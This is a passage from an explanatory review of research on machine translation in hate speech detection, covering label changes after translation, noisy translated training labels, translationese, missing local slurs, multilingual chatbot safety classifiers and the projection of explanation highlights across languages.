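The last column shows how many posts each model labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. The two small models at the bottom were much less consistent than the three larger ones.

A changed label can correct a mistake, so the middle column is not an error rate. Suppose translation changes a model's label for 18 of 100 posts. The model's accuracy rises by 6 percentage points if 12 of the changes correct mistakes and 6 introduce new ones, and falls by 6 points if those numbers are reversed. The study does not show which happened, because it compares the model's two labels with each other and not with the human labels that came with the datasets. Those human labels are not fully reliable either. Annotators had labelled as hateful 1,216 posts that all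 five models called normal in the original language, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues suspect that some of these human labels reflect the annotators' biases.

The last column is also ambiguous. The researchers call it the "missed-in-Urdu" rate and interpret it as harm that the model detects in English but misses in Urdu. This is probably right for some posts, where translation has helped, but the translator may have added abuse to other posts that were harmless, making the English label wrong.

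A platform considering translation needs to know how often a model flags a post in Urdu but passes its translation. The study does not report this rate. Subtracting the last column from the middle one leaves between 12% and 22% of posts, but this includes posts that switched between hateful and offensive, which would be flagged either way. A chart of label changes shows that the two small models, in particular, changed many labels from hateful or offensive to normal.

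Even if every changed label were an error, the main experiment couldn't show whether translation caused it. A model may translate a post badly, but it may also translate it perfectly and apply a stricter standard in one language than in the other, or give different answers to the same question by chance. The researchers included an English dataset as a control, but it doesn't show how much the models vary by chance, because its posts needed no translation and its rate of changed labels was therefore 0% by construction.

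The smaller test, with 125 posts, comes closer to isolating the translator's effect, because Kara-Isitt and colleagues also gave the models translations by Google Translate and NLLB. The table shows how often each translation's label differed from the original's.

| Model | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
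| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |

The posts and classifiers stayed the same, so most of the difference between the last two columns should come from the translations. Using NLLB instead of Google Translate changed the verdict on a further 9 to 16 posts, depending on the model. The researchers think NLLB's Urdu translations were worse. That is likely, but nobody rated them. The 12% to 15% that remains with Google Translate could come from translation errors, different standards in the two languages, or chance.

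Labels that stay the same after translation can also be wrong, since a model that cannot interpret a post can easily repeat its mistake. The models changed their labels least often for Urdu written in Latin letters, including posts that mixed it with English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that translation matters less here because such text has more in common with English. But GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the Latin-letter Urdu test used by Bokaei and colleagues.

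### Why do the experiments disagree?

The opening example suggests that translation should look better against a weak alternative than against a strong one. *Translate, then Detect* provides the best test of this because, for six languages, it compares translation with two alternatives using the same posts and translations. Translation beat the off-the-shelf classifier in all six languages, but it beat the purpose-trained one in only two, German and Turkish.

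The off-the-shelf classifiers show a similar pattern. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, the best one was trained on labelled posts in the same language, though from a different source, and translation led by an average of only 0.03. In the seven other languages with scores above 0.5, the best one seems to have been trained only on English examples, and translation led by an average of 0.14. The sample is small, and the averages hide some variation, since translation led by 0.10 in Portuguese.

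Perspective API's results in Roy and colleagues' study also fit this pattern, since it performed poorly on Russian and flagged many more comments when they were translated into English. Purpose-trained classifiers, by contrast, remain hard to beat. Bokaei and colleagues found that models trained on labelled posts in the target language outperformed GPT-4o and two smaller language models without such training in all 14 languages they tested.

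This does not fully explain why translation hurt performance in the studies by Chan and Wang and their colleagues, because most of their models had no special training in detecting hate speech in the original language. Another likely reason is that general-purpose language models process widely used languages far better than the older multilingual classifiers did. GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 0.75 on the Chinese posts and 0.80 on a separate English dataset, so switching to English offered little room for improvement. The Italian posts fit this explanation less well, since GPT-3.5 scored only 0.60 on them, which left plenty of room for improvement, and translation still made its performance worse.

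The choice of translator also matters. Chan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate the posts and then classify them. If the model cannot interpret the Tamil word for "with a slipper", it will miss the threat in the original and mistranslate it too. Translating its own input can help only if the model classifies English more accurately or reasons more carefully after translating. A separate translator can supply knowledge of the language that the classifier lacks. This difference does not fully explain the results, though, because Google Translate did not help with the memes.

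Two other results seem to favour letting a model translate for itself, but neither is strong. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better overall on its own translations than on the originals, and better in six of the seven low-resource languages. However, six of those seven are apparently the languages with the doubtful scores. *BanTH* (2024), a study of hate speech in Bangla written in Latin letters, reports that English translations generally worked better than Bangla ones. That supports judging posts in English, but it compares two translations rather than a translation and an original. *BanTH* also found that mistranslated dialect often led to wrong verdicts.

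The studies may also disagree because they measure success differently. *Translate, then Detect* mostly uses AUC, which depends only on how posts rank against each other. If translation lowered every post's score by the same amount, AUC would not change, but more hateful posts would fall below the platform's threshold. The studies that found a loss used F1, which is affected by such a shift. In Chan and colleagues' Italian results, the number of hateful posts caught fell by about a quarter after translation, and false positives fell by about a fifth, so much of the change could come from the model being less likely to flag any post, hateful or not. A platform could correct for that by lowering its threshold, but this would not help if hateful posts had become indistinguishable from harmless ones. If a model answers only yes or no, its answers don't show which has happened.

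The effect of translation probably also depends on the kind of hate speech. General toxicity datasets contain many plain insults, which often remain insulting in translation. Abuse of LGBTQIA+ people often depends on slang that names the target, and memes depend on sarcasm and shared references. Translation should cause more detection errors for these, but no study has compared the different kinds of content using the same models and translators.

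Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle the question. *Better to Ask in English* (2024) concludes that translation makes no significant difference to the models' predictions, although Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite it as showing that translating into English before classification improves results for South Asian languages. Its tests included judging whether one sentence follows from another and identifying topics, tasks in which slurs and tone hardly matter. Even there, the original Urdu worked better than any translation on one test.

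The strength of the alternative to translation therefore explains a good deal of the disagreement, particularly within *Translate, then Detect*, but the studies also differ in translator, measure and content. The balance between the two may already have shifted, since the newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025. Current models probably read most languages better, which makes it easier to do without translation, but they probably translate better too.

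## What does a classifier learn from translated training data?

If a developer translates the training examples instead of every incoming post, the classifier receives each post in its original language, so a bad translation can't hide the abuse in it. The platform also doesn't need a translation service for each request, which *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (2024) gives as the method's main advantage. Translating the training data can be cheap. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023) paid less than $100 to translate an English dataset of 223,549 Wikipedia comments into Finnish.

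The method assumes that the label given to an English post still applies to its translation. In the Finnish dataset, "You little son of a bitch" keeps the label "severe toxicity", but the Finnish version is much milder and can even express affection. A classifier trained on examples like this learns from incorrect labels.

### How wrong labels shift the threshold

In an invented example, a developer translates 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts and keeps their original labels. Translation softens 200 of the hateful posts so much that they read as harmless, and makes 10 of the harmless posts read as hateful. The training set now contains 810 texts that read as hateful, 10 of which are labelled harmless, and 1,190 that read as harmless, 200 of which are labelled hateful.

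| | Labelled hateful | Labelled harmless | Share with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as hateful | 800 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Reads as harmless | 200 | 990 | 16.8% |

The classifier sees only the translated text and the label. Let *p* be the true probability that a text with a given wording is hateful, going by what the translation says. Let *a* be the share of harmless-reading texts labelled hateful (0.168) and *b* the share of hateful-reading texts labelled harmless (0.012). A text can carry the label "hateful" either because it is hateful and the label is right, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or because it is harmless and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding the two gives *q*, the probability that the classifier learns:

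*q* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* + *a* = 0.82*p* + 0.168

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same formula for labels with class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the text is really hateful. By default, a classifier flags a text when *q* is above 0.5. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (0.5 − 0.168) ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.41

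The classifier therefore flags posts whose true probability of being hateful is above 0.41, instead of above 0.5. For example, a wording might be hateful in 45 cases out of 100, perhaps a mild insult next to the name of a group. The classifier should not flag it, but does because it has learned a probability of 0.54. The error changes the decision only for borderline posts like this one. A wording that is hateful in only 2 cases out of 100 gets a learned probability of 0.18, which is too high but still well below the threshold.

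Softening therefore has opposite effects in the two methods. If a platform translates posts before checking them, the classifier misses hateful posts that look harmless in translation. A classifier trained on softened posts learns that harmless wording can be hateful, so it flags too many posts.

But the over-flagging in this example depends on having equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 posts are hateful, which is close to the proportion in the Wikipedia dataset, and translation makes errors at the same rates as before. It softens 40 hateful posts and makes 18 harmless ones read as hateful. Now only 2.2% of the harmless-reading texts have the wrong label, compared with 10.1% of the hateful-reading ones. The threshold rises to 0.55, so the classifier flags slightly too little. The direction of the shift depends on which kind of text has the higher share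 of wrong labels. If the shares are equal and below half, the threshold stays at 0.5, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that, under this kind of noise, the best possible classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the correct labels only in its threshold. Both rank posts from least to most hateful in the same order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same theory to astronomy, notes that the two classifiers can have the same ROC curve, the curve from which AUC is calculated. A developer who looks only at AUC might therefore miss the problem. The developer can easily correct the threshold if they know the error rates or have some correctly labelled posts to tune on. In the first example, raising the threshold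 on the classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.58 would undo the shift.

### When the errors are not random

Translation systems tend to mistranslate a particular word in the same way repeatedly. This conflicts with the assumption so far that errors are random within each class, which would make every harmless-reading text equally likely to have a wrong label.

Suppose a system always translates one strong slur as the target language's word for "fool". The training set then contains 100 texts labelled hateful in which "fool" is the only hostile word, and 50 harmless texts that contained "fool" from the start. Two-thirds of these 150 labels are wrong. The classifier learns that "fool" is a sign of hatred and will flag even harmless texts that contain it. Raising the cut-off to 0.58 does not help, since the learned probability is about 0.67, and the ranking is now wrong too. *Robustness to Label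 Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) analyses this harder case, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the text itself.

The same error also causes the classifier to miss hateful content. Because the translation system replaced the slur with "fool" every time, the classifier learned to flag "fool" but was never trained on the slur that speakers of the target language use.

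A developer who tests the classifier on translated examples may not notice either problem, because the test set will also contain "fool" with the label "hateful", and the classifier's output will match those labels.

### How often do labels survive translation?

Researchers have seldom measured what hate speech classifiers learn from translated training data. The clearest figures come from a different task, in which a classifier labels pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The standard test, XNLI, consists of English sentence pairs that professional translators put into 14 other languages, with the English labels carried over.

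In *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) asked native speakers to relabel 200 pairs in each of three languages without relying on the English labels, and also had machine translations relabelled.

| Language | New label matches the original: human translation | New label matches the original: Google Translate |
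|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 90.5% | – |
| Hindi | 66.5% | 80% |
| Urdu | 60% | 71% |

Annotators disagreed with nearly a tenth of the labels even in English, so translation doesn't explain that share of the disagreement. The remaining disagreement is large. In one Urdu pair, the translator rendered "a pretty scary day" as a beautiful day, apparently by translating "pretty" and dropping "scary". As a result, the Urdu sentence no longer contradicts "It was a relaxing day", as the English one does. Translation seems to affect French labels much less. In a similar check reported in the XNLI paper, annotators recovered 85% of the labels in English and 83% in French.

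Surprisingly, Google Translate preserved more labels than professional translators did. Each percentage is based on only 200 pairs and could be off by several points, but the difference appears in both languages, and a second result supports it. A multilingual model trained on English pairs scored 74.0% on the human Urdu translations and 81.8% on machine translations of the same pairs. The French scores were closer, at 83.5% for human translations and 85.3% for machine translations. Machine translations also tend to be more literal, which may make them easier to classify as well as more faithful.

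Translation could make fewer labels wrong in hate speech data than in this task. One mistranslated tense can change the relation between two sentences, whereas a post with three insults is still insulting if one is lost. But many posts are hateful only because of a single word.

In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Al Sahili, Patras and Purver used language models, mainly GPT-5-mini, to translate tests of chatbot safety into 11 languages. To check whether harmful requests stayed harmful, they had Google's Gemma-3-12B judge 1,213 prompts in English and in each translation, without showing it the other versions. Its verdicts on the English and translated versions matched 92.6% of the time. Of the prompts it judged harmful in English, it judged 6.7% benign after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

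Much of this is due to the judge's own inconsistency. Gemma's labels matched the datasets' original labels for only 88.7% of the English prompts and for between 85.2% and 88.4% of the translations, a drop of at most 3.5 percentage points. Al Sahili and colleagues treat that drop as a rough indication of how many labels translation changed. In side-by-side comparisons with the originals, Gemma rated only 0.3% of the translations as softened, but the researchers warn that language models are lenient judges.

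These results suggest that a recent model preserves labels better than the XNLI translations did, at least for this material. Agreement was 99.2% on a set of plainly harmful requests and about 90% on two sets built around borderline cases. A request for help with a robbery is harmful however the translator words it. Hate speech depends much more on the wording, so agreement there is probably closer to that on the borderline sets, or lower.

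Some dataset builders do not assume that a label still holds after translation. For *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), researchers used Google Translate to translate difficult English examples into German, then had an annotator check each one in case the translation had introduced errors or the example made no sense in a German-speaking context. They kept 3,996 validated examples, about three-quarters of them hate speech. For the Ukrainian dataset, three native speakers instead compared samples from different translation systems, and the researchers chose Opus because it preserved toxic words better.

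### What translated text sounds like

A translated post can still have the correct label but be a poor example of how people write in the target language. Translated text tends to be simpler and more conventional than text originally written in that language, and it carries traces of the source language. A classifier trained on it may therefore perform worse on real posts.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, measured the effect of translationese on small language models. She trained each model on English text machine-translated from one of 24 languages, then compared these models with ones trained on native English. Training data is usually translated from English, but translating into English allowed her to use good English tests. It should also make translated data look better than it would in the usual direction, since machines translate into English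 better than into smaller languages.

The translated text had a much smaller vocabulary, with between 351,000 and 611,000 distinct words per sample, compared with about 836,000 in a native English sample of the same size. The models trained on translations were also worse at predicting native English web text. With the larger training set, their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was at least 20.96, compared with 15.25 for the model trained on native English. The gap was narrower for edited text such as news and travel guides.

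Some of the difference has other causes. The native model's training text came from the same web collection as that test, and web pages in Swahili or Icelandic cover different topics from English ones. Kunz also didn't test hate speech detection. Still, a smaller vocabulary could plausibly make hate speech harder to detect, because people have many ways to insult each other, and the classifier will learn only a few of them if the translator keeps choosing the most common word.

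Translationese can also mislead a classifier if a developer adds translated hateful posts to a training set whose harmless posts are all native. Software can easily tell translated text from native text, according to research that Kunz cites, so the classifier can separate many of the hateful posts from the harmless ones by style alone. It may learn that clumsy, translated-sounding text is hateful. Real hateful posts don't sound translated, so this lesson would be useless or harmful once the classifier is in use.

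### Missing slurs and targets: Hindi and Vietnamese

Training data translated from English reflects the groups that English speakers attack and the words they use, because translation does not add the slurs and targets of another society. An insult for an Indian caste or a Vietnamese politician, for example, will seldom appear in data translated from English.

In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023), Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues tested how much translated posts help when a developer has only a few native examples. They began with 450 harmless and 100 hateful posts in Hindi, and the same numbers in Vietnamese. They then added 50 to 350 hateful posts, either native or translated from English by Microsoft's service, and trained multilingual BERT on each mixture. All the test posts were native.

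They also tried two alternatives. In the first, they removed slurs and the names of people and groups from the English posts, translated the rest, and filled the gaps at random from lists of local names and slurs that native speakers had helped compile. In the second, they gave native hateful posts to a language model called BLOOM, which generated new ones. The table shows the macro F1 for each method, averaged over the seven amounts of added data.

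| Hateful posts added to the original 100 | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.3 |
| Native | 87.2 | 65.8 |
| Translated | 84.7 | 63.0 |
| Translated, with local names and slurs | 85.5 | 62.4 |
| Written by BLOOM | 84.9 | 63.9 |

Translated posts made almost no difference in Hindi and slightly lowered the score in Vietnamese. Adding more of them didn't help. Native posts raised both averages, though by less than 3 points, and in Vietnamese the benefit was gone once the researchers had added 350. With such small differences and only three training runs per score, the order of the bottom three rows means little.

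Khullar and colleagues blame the loss of relevant targets, and their examples show what they mean. The translator spelled out an English slur for Jewish people, and another for lesbians, in Hindi letters. Few Hindi speakers would use either word, so the classifier gains little from learning them. (The German researchers also found English slurs that Google had left untranslated, but judged them useful and kept them. English slurs may well turn up in real German posts.)

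Putting local targets into the translated data helped a little in Hindi and not at all in Vietnamese, which suggests that missing targets are not the whole explanation. The Vietnamese score did not improve even though the new terms strongly affected the classifier's decisions. Among the 20 most influential words, names and slurs from the lists accounted for 59% of the influence, up from 13% with plain translation. One reason may be that the lists were short, with 26 groups and 23 slurs for Vietnamese. Random replacement also produces some odd sentences. In one Hindi example, the person who "keeps showing up on my timeline" becomes Bhagat Singh, a revolutionary whom the British executed in 1931.

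The design may have made translation look worse than it needed to. All the harmless posts were native, so the translated posts differed from them in style as well as content, and the classifier could have learned the difference in style. The researchers did not test for this. Translating some of the harmless posts too would have made style a much less useful clue.

The classifiers did badly on a second Hindi test set, made up of posts that mix Hindi and English. The score was 50.8 with the original 100 hateful posts. Adding translated posts lowered it to 45.9, and adding more lowered it to 41.5. Adding native posts also hurt, as more training data of any kind generally lowered the score, except for BLOOM's posts, which kept it at about 51.

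### A better result in Finnish

Eskelinen and colleagues started with no labelled Finnish data. They translated the whole Wikipedia dataset, including the harmless comments, and trained classifiers to assign six labels, such as "insult", "threat" and "identity attack". They compared these classifiers with direct transfer, for which they trained a multilingual model, XLM-R, on the original English comments.

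The table shows F1 across all six labels. Three native speakers labelled the 2,260 comments in the second test, which come from Suomi24, a large Finnish discussion forum.

| Training data | Model | Translated Wikipedia comments | Native forum comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | XLM-R | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Finnish translations | XLM-R | 0.65 | – |
| Finnish translations | FinBERT (Finnish only) | 0.66 | 0.58 |

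Training on translations was clearly better than direct transfer. The first test was biased towards it because the same translator produced both the training and the test comments, but the advantage was at least as large on native comments. Some of the gain on native comments may come from FinBERT, which specialises in Finnish, but the two XLM-R results suggest that most of it comes from the translated training data.

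The forum scores look low partly because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline comments. When they reweighted the results to match the forum's real mix of comments, FinBERT's score rose to 0.67 and XLM-R's stayed at 0.45. The weights come from the scores of an earlier FinBERT classifier, so they may favour the newer one.

Eskelinen and colleagues also translated the Finnish training data back into English and trained a classifier on the result. It scored 0.67 on the original English test comments, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on the original data. Two rounds of translation lowered the score by only 0.02, so the translations must have kept most of the information behind the labels. The test can't show whether the Finnish was natural, though, because a literal translation that sounds absurd in Finnish may translate back into good English.

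This experiment shows no sign of over-flagging. Both English classifiers had a precision of 0.59, while recall fell from 0.81 to 0.77. That fits the earlier calculation for data with few hateful posts, but the researchers tuned the thresholds to maximise F1, which could have removed any shift.

The scores for individual labels are less encouraging for hate speech. On the forum comments, the FinBERT classifier found 82% of the obscene comments but only 32% of the identity attacks, the label closest to hate speech. Swearing seems to carry over from English better than attacks on groups do. A lack of Finnish targets in the translated data could explain this, but so could the much smaller number of identity attacks than obscene comments in the training data. The classifier also wrongly labelled the Finnish for "Are you possibly gay?" as toxic, probably because "gay" often appears in abusive comments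 in the English data and translation preserved that association.

The Finnish and Hindi results can be reconciled. Translation helped when the classifier would otherwise have had no examples in the target language, but did little when it already had 100 native hateful posts to learn from. Direct transfer was probably also a weak baseline for Finnish, because Finnish is unrelated to English and, as Bokaei and colleagues found, hate speech detection tends to transfer better between similar languages. The Finnish team also had far more translated data, about 160,000 training comments compared with a few hundred, and was mostly trying to detect general toxicity.

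### Newer models and chatbot safety

Both experiments used models that are now old. More recently, in *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA tested classifiers that check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply. They translated an English safety dataset into eight languages with Google Translate and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. They also trained a version on culturally adapted data. To adapt the data, one language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them in English for the target culture before translation. In the Indian version, for example, a request for a joke about Jews became a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.

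The first column of scores below is the average F1 for harmful content over eight tests. The second is the F1 on the prompts in the researchers' own test set.

| Classifier | Eight tests | Own test, prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no safety training | – | 77.6 |
| Trained on plain translations | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Trained on culturally adapted translations | 82.8 | 85.6 |

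Training on translated data raised the average by more than 17 points over the English-only classifier, but that classifier is an unusually weak comparison. On the researchers' own prompts, it did much worse than the general-purpose Llama model it is based on, which simply followed instructions. Training on translations improved on that Llama model by about 7 points, which is still useful and shows that translated examples can help a fairly modern language model.

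Cultural adaptation added only about 1 point. Nearly all of that came from two of the eight tests, and the score fell slightly on RTP-LX, a test meant to include toxic content specific to each culture. The adaptation may have been shallow, since Joshi and colleagues report that the rewriting model sometimes changed nothing or made only superficial changes. The model also worked in English, so it couldn't supply slurs that exist only in the target language.

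The researchers also varied the number of languages in the training data and tested each version on 17 languages, including many it had not trained on. Going from two training languages to four raised the score on their own prompts from 79.1 to 84.3, but going from four to twelve added only 1 point. The classifier seems to have learned to apply what it had learned about harmful English requests to any language that Llama can read. If it had been picking up the vocabulary of each language, every new language should have made a clear difference.

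That may be enough to recognise a dangerous request, but it would not teach a classifier an insult that only Moroccans use. The tests may also miss over-flagging. Several, including the Aya red-teaming set, are collections of harmful prompts, so a classifier would lose few or no points on them for flagging too much. Much of the test material, including the researchers' own, is also translated.

### Translated text inside multilingual models

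Direct transfer and general-purpose language models are the usual alternatives to translation, but they also learn from translated text. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes two ways this happens. Developers who lack text in a language sometimes add machine translations to a model's training data deliberately. They also collect translations by accident, because the web contains many of them. Much of the Catalan on the web, for instance, comes from Google Translate, even on official government sites.

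Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of the Basque word "uso", which means "dove" but is also an insult that questions a man's masculinity. In text translated from English, doves mostly stand for peace. If the word appeared mainly in such text in a model's training data, the model might fail to recognise it in a call for violence. They did not test this, and the models they discuss, such as XLM-R and multilingual BERT, are several generations old.

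Newer models were trained on far more text in most languages, but not all of the additional text is native. Kunz expects the share of machine-translated text in web data to grow quickly, and it is already highest in the languages with the least native text.

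## What goes wrong when a system must also explain its verdict?

A mistranslation can make the explanation for a verdict wrong even when the verdict is correct. When GPT-3.5 reduced "gay men" to "men" in Chan and colleagues' study, a classifier could still have flagged the insult, but its explanation would have named the wrong victims. Moderators need the explanation as well as the verdict to judge how serious a post is or to answer an appeal from its author.

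### Highlighted words and written reasons

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first benchmark dataset of rationales (highlighted words) for hate speech, with 20,148 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the groups it targeted. If most of them considered a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words responsible, usually about five. Classifiers that labelled posts accurately were often poor at identifying the reasons. In a reverse case, one model gave weight to several of the words that people had highlighted in an antisemitic post but labelled the post offensive instead of hateful.

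Highlights are less useful when the abuse lies in what a post implies. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no abusive word but implies that women are less qualified. The paper's English dataset therefore adds free-text explanations to 44,671 posts, naming the group each post targets and stating what it implies about them. The paper's models, now very old, judged fairly well whether a post was offensive (F1 of 0.79) but were poor at spelling out the implication. The dataset takes an explicitly American point of view, and its annotators all lived in the US or Canada.

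Translating such data is harder than translating labelled posts. The label "hateful" stays correct as long as the translated post still attacks a group, but a free-text explanation stays correct only if the post also keeps the same target and implication. Suppose a machine translates the remark about hiring into Spanish as "No deberíamos relajar nuestras normas para contratar a más mujeres" (we shouldn't relax our rules to hire more women). The translation still mentions women, but it now sounds like an objection to bending the rules, and "women are less qualified" no longer clearly follows.

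When a system explains its verdict by highlighting words in a translation, the translation must have the right words in the right places. Al Sharou and Specia report that Google's translator turned "piss off" into "rape". A system that highlights "rape" in that translation gives a false reason for its verdict.

### Moving the highlights

To reuse English rationales in another language, a developer has to find out where the highlighted words went. The usual method has three steps:

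1. A machine translates the post.
2. A word aligner, a program that matches words in a sentence with their counterparts in its translation, links the two versions.
3. The developer's software copies each highlight to the matching words, which researchers call label projection.

In an invented example, the English post is "North Germans rip off every customer", with "rip off" highlighted. A correct German translation is "Norddeutsche zocken jeden Kunden ab". The verb "abzocken" (to rip off) splits in two, with "jeden Kunden" (every customer) between the parts.

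The table shows three possible results. The score is an F1 for highlights, which is twice the number of correctly highlighted words divided by the sum of the number highlighted and the number that should have been.

| What the software does | Highlighted words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the highlight to each matching word | "zocken", "ab" | 1.00 |
| Also fills the gap between them | "zocken jeden Kunden ab" | 0.67 |
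| Overlooks "ab" | "zocken" | 0.67 |

Marking everything from "zocken" to "ab" includes "every customer" in the insult, which is untidy but keeps the meaning. Leaving out "ab" is worse, because "zocken" on its own means to gamble or play video games, but both errors get the same score.

The first method works best here, but it did worse in early experiments in *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2025), probably because word order often changes between languages. Ebing and Glavaš therefore fill the gaps, though they acknowledge that this fails for some German and Dutch sentences with split verbs. Another method puts brackets around the highlighted words before translation and relies on the translator to keep them. It wouldn't help in this example, because one pair of brackets can't enclose both halves of the verb without also enclosing the words between them.

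Ebing and Glavaš tested projection on finding names in 18 African languages and on labelling the parts of commands to digital assistants in 11 languages and dialects, but not on hate speech. Projection clearly improved on direct transfer, which had an average F1 of 64.9. Training on translated data with projected labels reached 74.9, and translating the text before labelling it and then carrying the labels back to the original reached 76.3. Bracket methods did about as well.

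The next table shows how many F1 points different choices added. Each row comes from a separate comparison, so the gains can't be summed.

| Choice | Training on translated data | Translating before checking |
|---|---|---|
| Best filter for doubtful matches, compared with none | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| Splitting text with a tool for the language instead of at spaces | Almost none | 9.9 |
| Better of two word aligners | 2.2 | 5.0 |

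Projection errors, like translation errors, matter much more when the system translates a post before checking it, because each one can highlight the wrong word in the post a moderator is reading.

Hate speech rationales are probably harder to project than names. "London" has an obvious counterpart in most languages, but an insult may become a four-word idiom, or the translator may drop it and leave nothing to highlight. Informal spelling adds to the difficulty. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that, even without translation, inconsistent spelling and transliteration make it harder to match a model's reasons to human rationales in posts that mix Hindi and English.

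### When a word is the wrong unit

German can split an insult into two words, while Arabic can join an insult to the words around it. For example, "and their dogs" is a single written word in Arabic, *wa-kilābuhum*. If "dogs" is the insult, a tool that highlights whole words will also mark "and" and "their". The highlighting can't show whether the classifier's verdict depended on the insult or on "their", which may signal that the writer is talking about another group.

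Lamsiyah and Mitkov (2026) consider this a general weakness in *Why Current XAI Is Not Enough for Arabic NLP*, their survey of research on explaining Arabic language systems. Most studies use a few techniques that score each word in a text by its influence on the result. But the important evidence may be smaller than a word, such as a stem, an attached pronoun or a missing vowel mark, or larger, such as a dialect phrase. They warn that an explanation can therefore look plausible while describing the wrong thing.

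The survey also argues that highlighting words is not enough to explain a verdict on harmful content, because the same word can be an insult, a quotation or a reclaimed term. Few studies have tested whether explanations remain useful across dialects and target groups. The survey doesn't measure how often explanations fail, so it is better evidence of what researchers have neglected than of the size of the problem.

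### HateXplain in four more languages

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's system to translate the English posts of Mathew and colleagues into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and transferred the highlighted hate speech rationales to the translations. Bilingual annotators checked 50 translations per language, apparently drawn from all three of the study's tasks, only one of which was hate speech. They judged that 86% to 92% fully kept the meaning and that 2% to 4% made the label wrong. They did not check whether the highlights were on the right words.

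The researchers then asked two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to label each translated post, copy out the words that justified the label, and write a short explanation. The words the models copied overlapped little with the human highlights, with average scores between 0.22 and 0.36. Bad projection is unlikely to be the main reason for the low overlap, because the models also scored only 0.33 and 0.29 on the original English posts, which needed no projection.

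In the main experiment, the models wrote some explanations in the language of the post and others in English, since a moderation team may well want its reports in English whatever the language of the posts. To test whether the words quoted in the explanations mattered, the researchers hid them and asked for a new verdict. With Chinese posts, hiding the words changed 71% of Qwen's verdicts and 88% of Llama's when the explanations were in Chinese, but only 52% and 68% when they were in English. The drop was smaller in the other languages, where it was only about 2 points for Llama. Accuracy barely changed, so the models were reaching nearly the same verdicts, but the reasons they gave in English had less to do with those verdicts.

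One Chinese post uses a slur for a group, calls its members trash, and tells them to leave the city. Llama quoted the slur when it explained its verdict in Chinese, but in English it left out the slur while quoting the rest of the sentence. The English explanation described hostility towards "a group", so a moderator who read only that version would not learn which group.

In this experiment, nobody had translated the post into English, and neither model had trained on the translated data. The result therefore shows that an English explanation can omit crucial evidence even when the model reads the original post. It does not show what a model learns from projected highlights.

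### How a generator could learn a false reading

Free-text explanations need no alignment, because a machine can translate the post and the explanation separately. But the two translations may not match. The explanation is more likely to be translated accurately, because it uses the plain, formal language that translation systems handle best, while posts are full of slang.

Suppose an English post insults someone with a slur for gay men, and its explanation reads "attacks gay men and implies that they are weak". A machine translates the slur into Spanish as "tonto" (fool) but translates the explanation correctly. An explanation generator trained on many such pairs learns to associate "tonto" with attacks on gay men. When a football fan later calls a referee "tonto", the generator writes in fluent Spanish that the post attacks gay men and implies that they are weak.

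The machine might instead make the same mistake in both texts. If "gay men" became "men" in the post and in the explanation, the two translations would agree, and a reviewer who compared only them would approve the pair. The generator would then learn to name the wrong target. Moving a threshold can sometimes correct a classifier that has learned from wrong labels, but it can't correct this error.

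This argument is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have trained an explanation generator on translated hate speech data and then had native speakers check its explanations of real posts. The nearest test concerns counter-narratives, which are replies meant to defuse hate speech. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (2024) translated English pairs of hateful posts and replies into both languages, and professionals corrected the translations. Models trained on the corrected pairs wrote much better replies than those trained only on raw machine translations, a result supported by manual evaluation. For Spanish, even training on the English originals worked better than training on the raw translations, though not for Basque. Translation errors can therefore harm a generator, but the study tested the quality of replies, not whether a model explains a post's meaning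 correctly.

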